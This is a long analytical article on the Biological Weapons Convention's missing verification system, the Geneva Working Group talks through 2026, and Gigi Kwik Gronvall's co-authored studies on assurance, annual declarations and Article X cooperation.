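# Gigi Kwik Gronvall on the Biological Weapons Convention and International Biosecurity Governance

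## The treaty, its missing verification system and Gronvall's part in the debate

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is the treaty that bans biological weapons, which are disease-causing organisms and toxins intended for hostile use. It opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force on 26 March 1975, and 188 countries have ratified it. In the *Science* article *50-Year-Old Bioweapons Treaty Is Dangerously Flawed, Researchers Say*, Richard Stone (2025) notes that no earlier international agreement had outlawed a whole class of weapons of mass destruction. The treaty has no system for checking whether its member countries, called states parties, comply.

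Gigi Kwik Gronvall, a biosecurity scholar at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in Baltimore, has worked for years, mostly with colleagues, on the treaty's lack of a verification system. Much of her work concerns measures that might partly substitute for one, such as better annual declarations, cooperation between countries and codes of conduct for scientists.

### What the treaty forbids and requires

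In the 1925 Geneva Protocol, governments renounced the use of biological weapons in war but remained free to own them, as *Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention* explained in Issues in Science and Technology after the 2001 anthrax letters. The BWC extended the ban to possession. Article I, reproduced in *The INTENT Framework* (2025) from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, prohibits states from having biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventing disease, for protection or for other peaceful purposes. It also covers weapons and delivery equipment designed for hostile use.

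Whether the treaty bans something depends on its purpose, a rule analysts call the general purpose criterion. Article I does not list forbidden organisms, not even anthrax or smallpox. Richard Guthrie, who writes daily accounts of the Geneva meetings, explains in CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that everything relevant to the treaty is prohibited unless a state holds it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. A laboratory may keep anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine but may not grow the same strain in bulk to fill bombs. Unlike a fixed list, the criterion also covers pathogens and toxins that nobody has found or made yet. The drawback is that an inspector can see a strain, a freezer or a fermenter but not what a state intends to do with it.

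Article III forbids states to pass such weapons or materials to anyone else, or to help anyone acquire them. Article IV requires each state to put the ban into effect at home. If one country suspects another of a violation, Article V provides for consultation between them, and Article VI lets a state take a complaint to the UN Security Council.

Under Article X, states undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful biology, and to apply the treaty without hampering one another's development. *BWC Article X* (Shearer, Vahey and colleagues, 2025), which Gronvall co-wrote, describes this as an added inducement for countries that had never considered a weapons programme and so had little to give up by joining.

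States have rarely used Articles V and VI, which deal with suspected violations, and neither has settled much. Cuba called the first Article V consultation in 1997, accusing the United States of dropping crop pests on its fields. The parties could not agree on what had happened. According to *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention's Contributions to Global Health Security*, which Think Global Health lists under Gronvall's name, the meeting produced a procedural report and a substantive one, but only the procedural report became public. Russia called the second consultation in 2022, alleging that Ukrainian public health laboratories with American support were breaking Article I. It then became the first state to invoke Article VI, and the Security Council rejected its case. Georgia, Ukraine and the United States answered that their joint work was legitimate and that they had documented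 it publicly for years.

Neither episode ended with a finding that both sides accepted. States can accuse one another under the treaty, but it has no standing body that could investigate the accusations on site.

### Why compliance is hard to check

Nuclear inspectors can count bomb material because it comes out of large and unusual plants and does not reproduce, so a missing kilogram stays missing. The Chemical Weapons Convention also has an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, and a chemical arsenal of military size takes bulk quantities of agent. Counting fails for living agents because they multiply. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Grunden and Tuovinen, 2025) adopts a definition of biological warfare agents under which their effect depends on their ability to multiply in the victim. They also multiply in a fermenter, so a state could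 truthfully declare every vial it owns and still grow a militarily useful stock from one of them soon after the inspectors had left.

Russia has nevertheless revived proposals for lists of pathogens and equipment and for quantitative accounting of materials. Littlewood and Lentzos (2024), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*, reject such accounting: "Material accountancy approaches will not work in the BWC." They give the legal reason, that the prohibition depends on an item's purpose rather than its quantity, and the biology also supports their conclusion.

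Inspectors learn little from the equipment either, because vaccine makers, universities and hospitals routinely use fermenters, freeze-dryers and containment laboratories. Export licensing of dual-use equipment (equipment fit for both peaceful and hostile work) can slow a buyer without revealing what the buyer plans. Testing has advanced most. Grunden and Tuovinen note that methods based on genetic material can work with 100 copies of a target sequence or fewer. Better instruments alone would not solve the problems that they say have hampered inspections, which are lack of access to suspect sites and deliberate concealment.

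Even with access, defensive work can be hard to tell from a weapons programme. A country that wants to protect its soldiers against a pathogen has to grow it, study how it spreads and test countermeasures, and a weapons programme would do much of the same. Stone describes a current case at Sergiyev Posad-6, a virus laboratory near Moscow where Soviet scientists once weaponised smallpox and Ebola. Satellite images from 2024 show Russia refurbishing the site and adding a high-level containment laboratory. Russia says it is developing defences, while the US State Department says Russia has an offensive programme. The images are compatible with both accounts, and the intelligence needed to decide between them is mostly secret.

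Direct talks can also go badly. In 2019 American defence officials asked their Chinese counterparts about experiments with marine neurotoxins in military laboratories. According to a former official whom Stone interviewed, the Chinese officials responded with a stream of counter-accusations, and China then broke off the talks.

Inspections can still be useful. Christopher Park, an arms control expert who had just retired from the State Department, told Stone that they need not be perfect, since they only have to "raise the cost of cheating". Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University added that moving or hiding a biological agent can destroy it, so even a cheat who escapes detection may lose time. On this view, inspections have to deter and delay cheating rather than prove that a state is innocent. Whether states would accept this lower standard and open their own laboratories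 to inspectors is a political question they have failed to resolve since the 1990s.

### From the failed protocol to the Working Group

In 1994 states parties set up the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a protocol, a legally binding addition to the treaty that would include verification. The talks ran into 2001, and states disagreed about more than verification. Shearer and colleagues describe Article X as one of the most fiercely contested subjects, with richer and poorer states divided over whether it existed to serve security or development. Export controls were just as divisive. Some states wanted to lift all restrictions on transfers between treaty members, while others regarded those restrictions as a safeguard against proliferation.

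In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put defence and commercial secrets at risk. This ended the negotiations. Littlewood and Lentzos report that China, Iran and Russia still blame that decision for most or all of the treaty's weakness. But the disputes over exports and Article X began before the rejection and have continued for a quarter of a century since, so it is doubtful that American support alone would have produced a working protocol.

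For two decades afterwards states held expert meetings and left verification aside. It came back at the Ninth Review Conference, the roughly five-yearly meeting at which states parties review the treaty and take decisions, in November and December 2022. Conditions were poor. Krasny (2024), in *The Biological Weapons Convention*, notes that delegates could not agree on the usual article-by-article review, because they could not agree on how to record the recent allegations of weapons work. They did agree to create a Working Group with a mandate to develop "specific and effective measures, including possible legally binding measures". It received 60 working days over four years and seven subjects:

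- cooperation under Article X
- science and technology
- confidence-building and transparency
- compliance and verification
- national implementation
- help for states facing a biological attack
- organisation and money

The first work plan reserved ten of the 60 days for compliance and verification. The conference also wanted two new permanent mechanisms, one to give states scientific advice and one to organise cooperation.

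The group works by consensus, so any state can block it. In December 2024, Russia blocked a widely supported plan from the chair, Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, to finish the two mechanisms first, at a Special Conference, and spend the remaining time on the harder subjects. Leonardo Bencini, Italy's chief negotiator, told the closing meeting that the world would be "completely unprepared" for a biological attack the next day.

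The group began 2025 with that ill feeling. In *Science Diplomacy to Reinforce the Biological Weapons Convention*, Saric, Invernizzi and colleagues (2025) recount that the group made progress on a draft final report in August, and that in September President Trump used his UN address to pledge American leadership on enforcing the treaty. The Ninth Review Conference had asked the group to finish its work by the end of 2025 if possible, but it did not. Guthrie recorded in December that the group had scheduled an extra session for February 2026.

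That February session raised the share of provisionally agreed text from about 60 to 75 per cent. After the August session it was 93.5 per cent, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), which cites the Implementation Support Unit, the small UN office in Geneva that serves the treaty. That figure overstates the progress made, because delegations agree each paragraph on the assumption that they will later agree the whole, and nothing binds them to the parts if the whole fails. On the opening day in August, several delegations declined to confirm in plenary what they had accepted in informal talks, which visibly irritated the chair.

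The remaining few per cent covered the oldest disputes: sanctions and export denials, who may pay into a cooperation fund, how far the new bodies should work by consensus, and whether the annual Meeting of States Parties may take decisions between Review Conferences. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions. In August the United States also questioned the words "legally-binding" in the verification text and resisted letting bodies other than states parties, such as the European Union, pay into the cooperation fund.

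The draft is modest on verification. Delegates broadly agree that the Tenth Review Conference should set up a further working group, open to all states parties, to discuss compliance and verification, but they still disagree about whether every measure would have to be legally binding. If the Geneva talks fully succeeded, they would produce a science advisory body, a cooperation mechanism and more talks about verification, but no inspections.

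The tenth session, the last under the group's mandate, opened on 7 December 2026 and runs to 11 December, according to UNODA's official meeting page, *Working Group on the Strengthening of the Biological Weapons Convention*. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reported that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged delegates in a video address on the first day to reach consensus that week. According to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026), he reminded them that the treaty still has no permanent body to assess science, no dedicated mechanism for cooperation and no means of verifying compliance.

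The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) quotes the group's mandate, under which an agreed report would go to the Tenth Review Conference, or sooner to a Special Conference if states ask for one. The Tenth Review Conference is due in 2027 but had no dates when the December session opened. The Meeting of States Parties on 14–16 December is to set them.

Bencini, who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding". Guthrie already hears individual delegates wondering whether another forum might work better, and thinks the 1925 Geneva Protocol is the obvious candidate. The Protocol would suit investigations of alleged use but would do little about possession, which the BWC later banned.

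### Gronvall's work and her case for the treaty

Gronvall trained as an immunologist. Her doctorate at Johns Hopkins was on how T cells, a type of immune cell, recognise their targets. She then held a research post at the US Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, the base where the United States once developed biological weapons. According to the Hertz Foundation's *Gigi Kwik Gronvall, PhD*, she is a founding member of the Center for Health Security, where she is now a Senior Scholar, and a professor at the Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health.

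She has also advised the U.S. government, whose treaty policy she studies. From 2010 to 2020 she sat on a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense on reducing threats from weapons of mass destruction. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Gigi Kwik Gronvall, PhD* lists her as a member of the State Department's advisory board on arms control and international security. According to the same page, she has presented recommendations on the governance of science to BWC meetings in Geneva.

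Her main research on the treaty is a series of three interview studies with Matthew Shearer and other colleagues about "assurance", their word for the degree of certainty that states are meeting their obligations. The studies contain the team's joint conclusions and the opinions of the diplomats and experts they interviewed, which are not necessarily her own views. Separately, *Diplomacy disrupted* (Sundelson, Gronvall and Ackerman, 2025) analyses the role of Russian accusations at the 2022 conference.

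When *Science* marked the BWC's fiftieth anniversary, Gronvall illustrated the treaty's worth by recalling that the United States previously had one of the largest biological weapons programmes in the world. "Leaders chose to walk away from that capability," she said. *The Problem of Biological Weapons* (2001) describes the programme's wartime facilities, which included a research site at Fort Detrick with some 250 buildings and about 3,400 staff, and a plant near Terre Haute, Indiana. The plant had twelve 20,000-gallon fermenters and could fill 500,000 anthrax bombs a month, but the war ended before it began weapons production.

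The example shows that a great power can renounce biological weapons. It is weaker evidence that the treaty caused the renunciation, because President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in November 1969, more than two years before the BWC opened for signature. The treaty turned a presidential decision, which a successor could have quietly reversed, into a legal obligation shared with other states. The Soviet Union accepted the same obligation but kept making weapons in secret, including anthrax at a plant in Kazakhstan that American specialists helped dismantle in the 1990s.

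Stone credits the treaty with the closure of more than 20 offensive programmes, and Guthrie says it played a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely as many had feared. Grunden and Tuovinen, whose main subject is the 1925 protocol, are more reserved. They think deterrence, technical limits and the difficulty of using the weapons may also explain why nobody has used them on a mass scale. Heat and explosions can damage biological agents, and the agents can infect the side that releases them. The treaty's exact share of the credit will stay uncertain because no one can observe the past fifty years without it. Gronvall's claim still holds in a narrower sense, because the ban gives governments that have chosen restraint a common rule to hold each other to, even though it provides no way to find out who is breaking it.

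## Verification, assurance and annual declarations

Since the protocol talks collapsed in 2001, governments have kept arguing about verification without agreeing on what the word means. At an American event during the treaty's 2018 expert meetings, panellists said that no country could prove that all its biological work was peaceful, and that nobody could find and inspect all of it. Many other governments want to see more of one another's laboratories and be surer of what goes on there, but do not ask for proof.

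In *BWC Assurance* (2022), Shearer, Potter, Gronvall and two colleagues tried to get past the dispute over verification by avoiding the word. They interviewed diplomats and experts about "assurance", their looser term for certainty about compliance, and didn't define it exactly because that could have started a new dispute. The United States and Russia both used the term in official statements in November 2021, though the authors decline to guess whether the interviews influenced this. A peer-reviewed version, *BWC assurance* (2023), followed in the Nonproliferation Review.

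### How diplomats understand verification

Between August 2020 and July 2021 the team held 36 online interviews, 16 with members of national delegations and 20 with independent experts. The interviewees came from 20 countries, and the published list includes officials from China, France, Pakistan and Russia. Each explained what "verification", "compliance", "confidence", "monitoring" and "strengthen" meant to them, and then which measures would make them more certain that other states were following the rules. The team promised not to attribute remarks to anyone.

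Three researchers then coded the interview notes, labelling each passage by subject. A comment that laboratory visits cost too much might carry one label for visits and another for funding. They applied 219 labels a total of 10,307 times. The team looked most closely at subjects that came up in at least ten interviews, or that delegations and experts raised at clearly different rates. It also added subjects it already thought important, so that a telling remark by one person would not be overlooked.

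These counts measure what people talked about, which may differ from what their governments support. The authors say the results do not necessarily represent states parties as a whole. Some officials may have given personal views, and others may have been unwilling to discuss a sensitive subject with an American organisation. The team worked from notes instead of transcripts and held every interview in English, which is a real weakness in a study of what words mean. The interviews are good evidence that some people who know the treaty hold a view, but they can't reliably show how many governments share it.

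Interviewees disagreed most about what "verification" means. Some thought it required concrete evidence that nothing illegal was going on, which they believed biology made impossible. Others expected it to increase transparency and accepted that some doubt would remain. Interviewees also disagreed about whether to check the accuracy of a state's declarations, its compliance with the bans in Articles I to III, or all its duties, including helping other states. It was also unclear whether a state would have to prove its innocence or its examiners would have to prove its guilt. One delegation said the protocol negotiations had already settled the definition, while another said that some states use the ambiguity as a smokescreen.

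Later writers have built on this finding. NTI's *Creating a Verification Protocol* (2022) cites it and reports some agreement among experts that a verification system should monitor data continuously and focus less on reaching a yes-or-no verdict. UNIDIR's *Verifying the BWC* (2023), a primer from the UN's disarmament research institute, adds that a system must be intrusive enough to detect cheating, yet still protect military and commercial secrets and be cheap to run.

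Shearer and colleagues conclude that states should perhaps begin by agreeing on the key terms, because otherwise they may be negotiating about different things. This is sensible but probably optimistic, because a government that demands proof and one content with transparency disagree about how much risk to accept, and shared definitions would not change that. Any delegation that benefits from the confusion has no reason to end it, and can use the consensus rule to stop others from doing so.

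### Packages of partial measures

The paper's other main conclusion, which does not depend on an agreed definition, is that no single measure can show whether a state is complying. States should therefore combine several measures, chosen so that one makes up for another's weakness. They could adopt these step by step, without waiting for a full protocol or for every country to join.

Interviewees offered no new measures, and one remarked that the treaty would be perfect if states could somehow combine all the old proposals. Several preferred gradual progress to stalemate, including some who ultimately wanted a binding protocol. One expert cited the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, where willing countries went ahead without the great powers and put pressure on the rest.

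A simple set of measures might start with a state declaring a laboratory. Visitors could then check whether the building matched the description, and other governments could ask about anything that did not. Each step makes a false declaration harder to sustain. The steps help less if they all rely on the goodwill of the same state, because a government that lies in its declaration will also choose which rooms the visitors see. Consultations, peer reviews and inspections differ in how much they depend on that goodwill.

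Consultation is already one of the treaty's binding obligations (United Nations, 2025). Under Article V, one state can ask another a specific question about an activity and receive an explanation, along with any documents the other state chooses to supply. Three delegations in the assurance study were among those that discussed using the article more. Article V keeps a dispute among treaty members, whereas a complaint under Article VI goes to the Security Council, where permanent members have vetoes.

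Interviewees said that consultations are so rare that requesting one looks like an accusation, and that routine use and fixed procedures would help reduce this stigma. Russia probably made the stigma worse in 2022, after these interviews, when it invoked Article V against the United States and Ukraine. Even a friendly consultation provides only explanations, with no independent check of the facts.

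In a peer review, a state invites foreign experts to look at its laboratories, rules and safety practices. France ran the first pilot in 2013. In *Enhancing Transparency for Bioscience Research and Development*, a report for NTI, Stiefel, Essix and colleagues (2025) count 43 participating states in six exercises. Visitors learn how a country applies its own laws, and good practices can spread between countries.

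Visitors learn much less about hidden work, because the host decides which buildings, people and papers they see. One delegation told Shearer and colleagues that visits controlled in this way provide only a false sense of assurance. The objection is sound as a point about compliance, since a good visit can show that a government is competent and fairly open at one site but cannot show that sites left off the programme are compliant. A refusal to host does not reveal much either, because so few states have hosted a visit.

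Inspections can be outside the host's control if the rules guarantee access. Inspectors could make routine visits, perhaps to sites chosen at random, or visit at short notice after a specific suspicion. They would check a laboratory's account of its work against its notebooks, its purchase records and swabs from its equipment and drains.

Iraq shows what this can achieve. Stiefel and colleagues recount that in 1995 UN inspectors confronted Iraqi officials with documents showing that the country had imported more growth media, the nutrients used to culture microbes, than it needed for civilian purposes. The documents alone did not prove that Iraq had a weapons programme, but it eventually admitted to one. The UN had imposed these inspections after Iraq lost a war, whereas states parties to the BWC would have to accept them voluntarily.

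States would also have to find inspectors and agree on procedures, laboratories and the grounds for a visit. Delays in reaching agreement would give a violator time to remove evidence. Interviewees in the assurance study thought the main obstacles were political. One delegation supports verification but called intrusive activities unacceptable because they encroach on sovereignty. Accepting that objection would rule out most of what makes an inspection useful.

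### What the annual declarations reveal

States agreed in 1986 to exchange confidence-building measures (CBMs), annual forms on which they report their biological activities. The forms now cover laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks, scientific publications, legislation, past offensive programmes and vaccine plants. States expanded the forms in the early 1990s and have changed them little since. They call the declarations "politically binding" but still disagree about whether that makes filing compulsory.

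Gronvall, Shearer and three colleagues next studied these forms in *BWC confidence-building measures* (Shearer, Potter et al., 2024). They held 37 interviews with 53 people from May 2023 to January 2024. Of the 53, 38 worked on or with national delegations and 15 were independent experts, and together they represented 24 countries. The team coded the material much as before, but this time worked mostly from corrected transcripts.

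The sample is skewed towards states that already take part. Of the 23 interviews with delegations, 17 were with regular filers, three with states that had filed their first declaration in 2022 or later, and only two with states that had filed rarely or never. About half the invitations to delegations went unanswered. The authors accept that they still know too little about why some states do not take part.

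In 2023, 104 states filed a declaration, the first time the number had passed 100. Governments can read all of these declarations, but outside researchers can read only the 31 that are public, which cover about one state party in six. Participation has kept growing. CBW Events (2025), which puts the 2023 figure at 106, counted 113 declarations in 2024 and 101 by mid-August 2025. About four in ten states parties did not file in 2024.

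Interviewees also worried about the accuracy of declarations. States are unlikely to report anything incriminating, and some honest declarations contain mistakes or rest on different ideas of what counts as biodefence. The forms are outdated because they focus on floor space and staff, although small teams can now do work that once took a large plant. They may also miss dangerous research outside the highest-security laboratories.

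A perfect record of filing annual declarations is weak evidence of compliance. Stiefel and colleagues list Russia among the nine states that have filed every year since 1987, when the Soviet Union was still running its secret weapons programme.

### Would easier forms and real analysis raise participation?

Governments make little use of the declarations they receive. The treaty's Implementation Support Unit publishes participation figures but has neither the staff nor the mandate to analyse the contents. States may file in any of the six official UN languages. One interviewee recalled an estimate of about $1 million a year for manual translation, nearly half the treaty's annual budget. A 2024 update to the online portal added automatic translation, but only for public declarations, because it relies on outside software.

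The authors want to make annual declarations easier to file and more useful. Tick boxes and clearer instructions would save work, and states could drop questions whose answers are now online. A state filing for the first time could begin with a single form, as Japan proposed in 2022, and add others in later years. A central team could summarise the declarations each year and point out changes.

The authors expect these steps to reinforce one another. If governments use the declarations more, states will have more reason to file them, and the declarations will become more useful as more states file. At present, the data are too thin to give states much reason to file, so the data stay thin.

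Their main numerical evidence concerns the first declaration, which interviewees described as by far the hardest. By 2020, 128 states had filed at least once, and 88 of them, or 69 per cent, filed in at least half of the years that followed. Without the early adopters that have filed consistently since the first five years, the figure is 54 of 90, or 60 per cent. They infer that help with a first declaration could have lasting effects.

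The inference is plausible, but the figures do not establish it. States that file a first declaration unprompted probably have more staff and more interest in the treaty than states that never file, so they would be more likely to continue anyway. A country that files once because a donor paid for a workshop may not continue. And 40 of the 128 fell below the halfway mark, so some states stop even after doing the hardest part.

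The full cycle is also untested. Declarations have increased almost every year for a decade, although there was no central analysis and the forms changed little, so something else must explain much of the growth. Analysis could even discourage some states from submitting them. The authors concede that governments might see it as an audit, and they suggest a cooperative way of asking follow-up questions that is less formal than Article V.

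Adding questions carries a similar risk. Russia has proposed that states also declare military biological work abroad and animal vaccine plants. Several interviewees thought the proposal was politically motivated and feared that it would cast suspicion on legitimate cooperation with poorer countries.

The case for filing annual declarations is stronger where the filing state itself benefits. Many delegations said that collecting the information had shown them which laboratories and agencies their own country had, and doing so can also expose gaps in national law. A government learns this whether or not anyone else reads its declaration.

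Any state can publish its annual declaration now, without other states' agreement. Several interviewees suspected that some governments do not know theirs is restricted. New declaration forms would probably require consensus, and one proposal is for a dedicated group to revise them between 2028 and 2031.

### The objection from supporters of a binding protocol

Many states parties still want a legally binding protocol with verification, and some fear that progress on smaller measures will make one less likely. One delegation in the assurance study opposed the approach, partly because assurance cannot replace verification, although it granted that assurance could make states more predictable and reduce tension. Other critics worry that a government that dislikes inspections could find it easier to refuse anything more if it can point to better declarations.

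The authors answer that assurance should run alongside talks on a protocol, and that better declarations could be an intermediate step towards one and might remain useful even after states had agreed it. These arguments show that assurance and a protocol are compatible in principle, but governments might still stop pressing for inspections once they had something easier.

The critics have some historical support. Shearer and colleagues themselves cite earlier experts who thought the poor value of the first declarations had helped motivate the protocol negotiations. If those experts were right, stronger declarations might reduce the pressure for a protocol.

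Refusing to settle for less than a protocol also has a downside. Over the past quarter-century, the states that did so got no protocol, and the declarations changed little. A state that wants inspections therefore gives up little by publishing its declaration or helping a neighbour to file. It has more reason to be cautious when negotiators offer a package of voluntary measures as the final settlement.

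### The 2025 proposals

Stiefel and colleagues look for measures between the present declarations and full verification, a range they call "enhanced transparency". They do not necessarily advocate full verification. Open Philanthropy funded their report and both Johns Hopkins studies. Several of the report's recommendations overlap with Gronvall's joint work, including simpler forms, help for first-time filers and yearly analysis of the declarations. Stiefel and colleagues would also raise the four-person Support Unit's budget from about $2.1 million to $10 million a year and make its mandate permanent.

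Their largest departure from the Johns Hopkins approach is to collect information without needing a state's consent, which addresses the weakness of packages that rely entirely on the suspected state's cooperation. Analysts, perhaps with AI, could use satellite images, trade records and scientific publications to work out what normal research looks like and then spot deviations. But an unusual purchase or a new building may have an innocent explanation, and analysts would still need someone with access to check.

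The NTI team also wants states to agree on a threat model, a description of the weapons programmes that the system should detect. Many governments keep their own models secret, and some experts worry that a cheating state could learn from a published one what to avoid. The team also recommends testing the collection of samples during site visits. Sampling would make a visit harder to stage, but the objection about false assurance would remain as long as the host chose the site.

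In *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention*, written for the International Science Council, Zakaria and Naik (2025) go further towards judging states. They cite the assurance study on the lack of an agreed meaning of verification, which they define as the process of judging compliance. Under their proposal, a new or existing treaty body would compare revised declarations with public information and with states' existing reports to the World Health Organization and under UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which aims to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other non-state groups. In one version, each state would then receive one of five grades, from "fully compliant" to "incomplete compliance", and could appeal.

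The grades would separate states that lack money or laboratories from states with no such excuse, so help could go to the former. But the proposal also allows funding cuts after several years without reports, and those cuts could fall on the countries least able to file.

A more serious problem is that the grades measure reporting and safeguards. Zakaria and Naik say their scale cannot establish non-compliance, which in their scheme requires an investigation of an outbreak. But a state can break Article I without releasing a weapon. If a state made a weapon in secret and it never caused an outbreak, monitoring might raise suspicions, but the state could keep its top grade.

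## Cooperation and assistance under Article X

Article X concerns what governments can get from the treaty, which is one reason many poorer countries belong to it. It also affects the prospects for verification. According to CBW Events' *International cooperation and assistance at WG6* (2025), a commitment to improve how states carry out Article X was key to consensus at the 2022 Review Conference, which put verification back on the agenda.

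### Two duties and no standard

Article X requires states to share peaceful biology and to avoid hampering one another's development. Sharing includes exchange, but states "in a position to do so" must also help develop and apply discoveries, for instance to prevent disease. The duty not to hamper, quoted in UNODA's *International Cooperation and Assistance*, protects economic and technological development as well as international cooperation in peaceful biology. Governments can largely meet this duty by leaving legitimate trade alone, while sharing takes money and staff.

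Article X does not specify how much a state must share, with whom, or who would judge whether it had done enough. A protocol might have settled this, but without one each government interprets the article for itself. A donor can cite a long list of projects to show that it complies, while a country still waiting for equipment disputes this by citing its unanswered request.

The Soviet bloc introduced the cooperation clause in 1971, with wording largely borrowed from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It attracted little controversy at first. As the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly low- and middle-income countries, gained influence, attention shifted from not hampering development to supporting it. During the protocol talks, the movement wanted a Cooperation Committee to oversee Article X, but other states resisted letting the committee prescribe new measures or assess compliance.

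Shearer, Gronvall and three colleagues examined this dispute in the third assurance study, *BWC Article X*, using much the same method as before. Between June 2024 and January 2025, they held 35 interviews with 48 experts from 26 countries. Twenty-nine of the experts worked on or with national delegations, nine came from international organisations and ten were independent. The interviewees included the Working Group's outgoing chair and the diplomats from Canada and the Philippines who were leading its talks on cooperation.

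Most of the nearly 150 invitations to delegations went unanswered, and the team could not interview several states that care most about Article X, particularly about sanctions. The published list of participants includes no official from Cuba, Iran or Venezuela, the three countries most prominent in these complaints. The team used those states' past statements instead.

### A bargain or a security treaty

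Several delegations, mainly from non-aligned and poorer countries, told the team that development is central to the BWC. One interviewee described a "grand bargain" in which states permanently give up biological weapons in return for access to biology for peaceful purposes, which would make withholding technology a breach of the deal.

Other interviewees, mostly from Western and richer countries, see the BWC as a disarmament treaty and think its assistance should serve that purpose. They would focus it on national laws against biological weapons and preparation for deliberate attacks. Other bodies, such as the World Health Organization, already run general public health programmes, and the BWC has little money to duplicate them. One independent expert went further, arguing that Article X was only meant to stop the treaty from obstructing legitimate work. The wording does not support that,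 because states able to help "shall also co-operate".

The wording also does not oblige anyone to grant every request. The authors point out that if it did, a single unmet request would put all states parties in breach. They favour a narrower focus on deliberate threats, partly because preparing for an attack also helps a country deal with natural outbreaks. But a laboratory that a donor equips to diagnose ordinary disease would also be useful in an attack, so the overlap is no reason to prefer the narrower focus. The better argument for it is that the treaty's budget is small.

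### Why requests and offers do not match

In 2011 states parties set up a database where governments could request or offer assistance. By 2024 it held 76 requests and 30 offers. The requests and offers mostly concern different things, so more offers alone would not close the gap. According to the delegations, requests tend to be for general capacity or for biological materials and technology, while offers tend to concern non-proliferation and national legislation.

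None of the interviewees could name a partnership that had come about through the database. Several people with experience of donor delegations knew of no response to any offer posted there. Only states parties can see the requests, partly because a request exposes a weakness, but some governments are still reluctant to post one. Others do not know exactly what they need and may post a request too vague to answer.

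Many governments contact the Implementation Support Unit directly, and its staff look for a suitable offer and put the two sides in touch. This has reportedly led to successful partnerships that the database does not record. They are stronger evidence for the value of the unit's staff than for that of the database, because the staff do the matching. The authors, however, take them as a sign that the database works better than its data suggest.

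The two totals are also a poor measure of how much cooperation there is, since most of it happens through bilateral agreements, international organisations and private projects. One expert suggested that diplomats in Geneva sometimes complain of neglect because they do not know what is happening in laboratories at home. Governments can publish reports on their Article X work, but only 12 states, the European Union and one donor partnership had done so, and many interviewees rarely or never read them. The English text was also unclear about the schedule, and CBW Events reports that in August 2026 delegates had to check the other language versions to confirm that "biannually" meant every two years.

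Shearer and colleagues want states to decide whether the database should only list requests and offers or actively match them, and then redesign it to do so. In the meantime, any government can post more precise requests and record its successes. The October 2025 draft from the BWC Working Group would also have national contact points tell other states what their countries need, and would create an international laboratory network to provide training and expert advice and pair laboratories in different countries. Better contact points would help make requests less vague, but donors could still offer what they prefer.

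### The proposed cooperation mechanism

Canada and the Philippines drafted the leading model for the new cooperation mechanism. A 20-member Steering Group would manage the programme and a voluntary trust fund, and hold its own annual meeting. A Cooperation Advisory Group, open to all states parties, would meet alongside the yearly Meeting of States Parties to oversee the Steering Group and discuss concerns about Article X. The Support Unit would gain staff, and Review Conferences would still make the final decisions.

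The model combines a small body that can act quickly with a large one in which every state can participate. Interviewees warned that the large body could stall if it needed consensus. But a small body leaves most countries out, and the usual allocation of seats by political group treats the diverse Non-Aligned Movement as a single bloc. Several interviewees preferred to allocate seats by geographic region. Iran and the Non-Aligned Movement still favour something closer to the old Cooperation Committee, whereas most support is for a mechanism that could neither judge compliance nor overrule a refusal to export.

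Negotiators have had more difficulty agreeing on funding. India reminded the August 2026 session that the trust fund was originally going to draw on mandatory contributions and became voluntary only to help reach consensus. Voluntary funding gives donors more influence. CBW Events reported that earlier in 2026 delegates discussed letting donors observe the Steering Group if they gave more than a set share of the annual target, 10 per cent for states and 20 per cent for others. Some feared that this would give funders too much influence, while others feared that funders would give less without it.

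No other delegation in the August plenary supported the American objection to contributions from outside the states parties. The Netherlands warned that it was unlikely to contribute if the European Union could not. The EU already helps pay for the sponsorship programme that brought 33 experts from developing countries to that session. A small group led by Canada and South Africa drafted new wording on the fund, but the session ended without agreement on it.

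Some donors worry that the mechanism could hold up projects that already work by forcing all assistance through one political body. One donor delegation wanted credit under Article X for its broad health programmes but wanted the mechanism to stay within the "BWC's niche". A non-aligned delegation said that states should judge cooperation by its results rather than by the channel it goes through.

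### The pillar framework

Shearer and colleagues propose dividing cooperation into three pillars according to how closely each activity relates to biological weapons. The mechanism's role and the source of funding would differ by pillar.

| | Pillar 1 | Pillar 2 | Pillar 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activities | Defence against deliberate attacks, national laws, laboratory security, recruiting new states parties | Disease surveillance, laboratory safety, development and production of vaccines and drugs | Commercial biotechnology, projects under other treaties or separate partnerships |
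| Role of the mechanism | Approves and oversees projects | Matches requests with offers | Shares information about outside opportunities |
| Money | Mandatory contributions, with voluntary additions | Voluntary contributions, which donors may earmark | Sources outside the BWC |

States would first agree by consensus which activities belong in the first pillar, and would review the list regularly. Every state party would then help fund these activities through its regular dues. Since each government would have approved the list, none would have to pay for work it considered inappropriate. The payments would also set a minimum standard for taking part in Article X. If a state receiving assistance had difficulty paying, it could put its dues towards its own projects.

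For the second pillar, the mechanism would bring partners together but leave them to choose and run their projects. International organisations and private groups could also make offers. For the third pillar, it would only pass on information, so that the BWC did not spend money on work others already fund. According to the paper, the framework would not restrict existing projects or narrow what Article X requires.

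The framework would finally give governments a standard they could check, but its division into pillars favours the security reading of Article X. Much of what poorer countries request, such as technology transfer, would probably fall into the second or third pillar, where donors could still decline. Mandatory funding would go mainly to the kind of work donors already offer. States would also need consensus on what belongs in the first pillar, which would revive the argument about what Article X is for. The negotiations have moved away from the mandatory funding that the first pillar needs.

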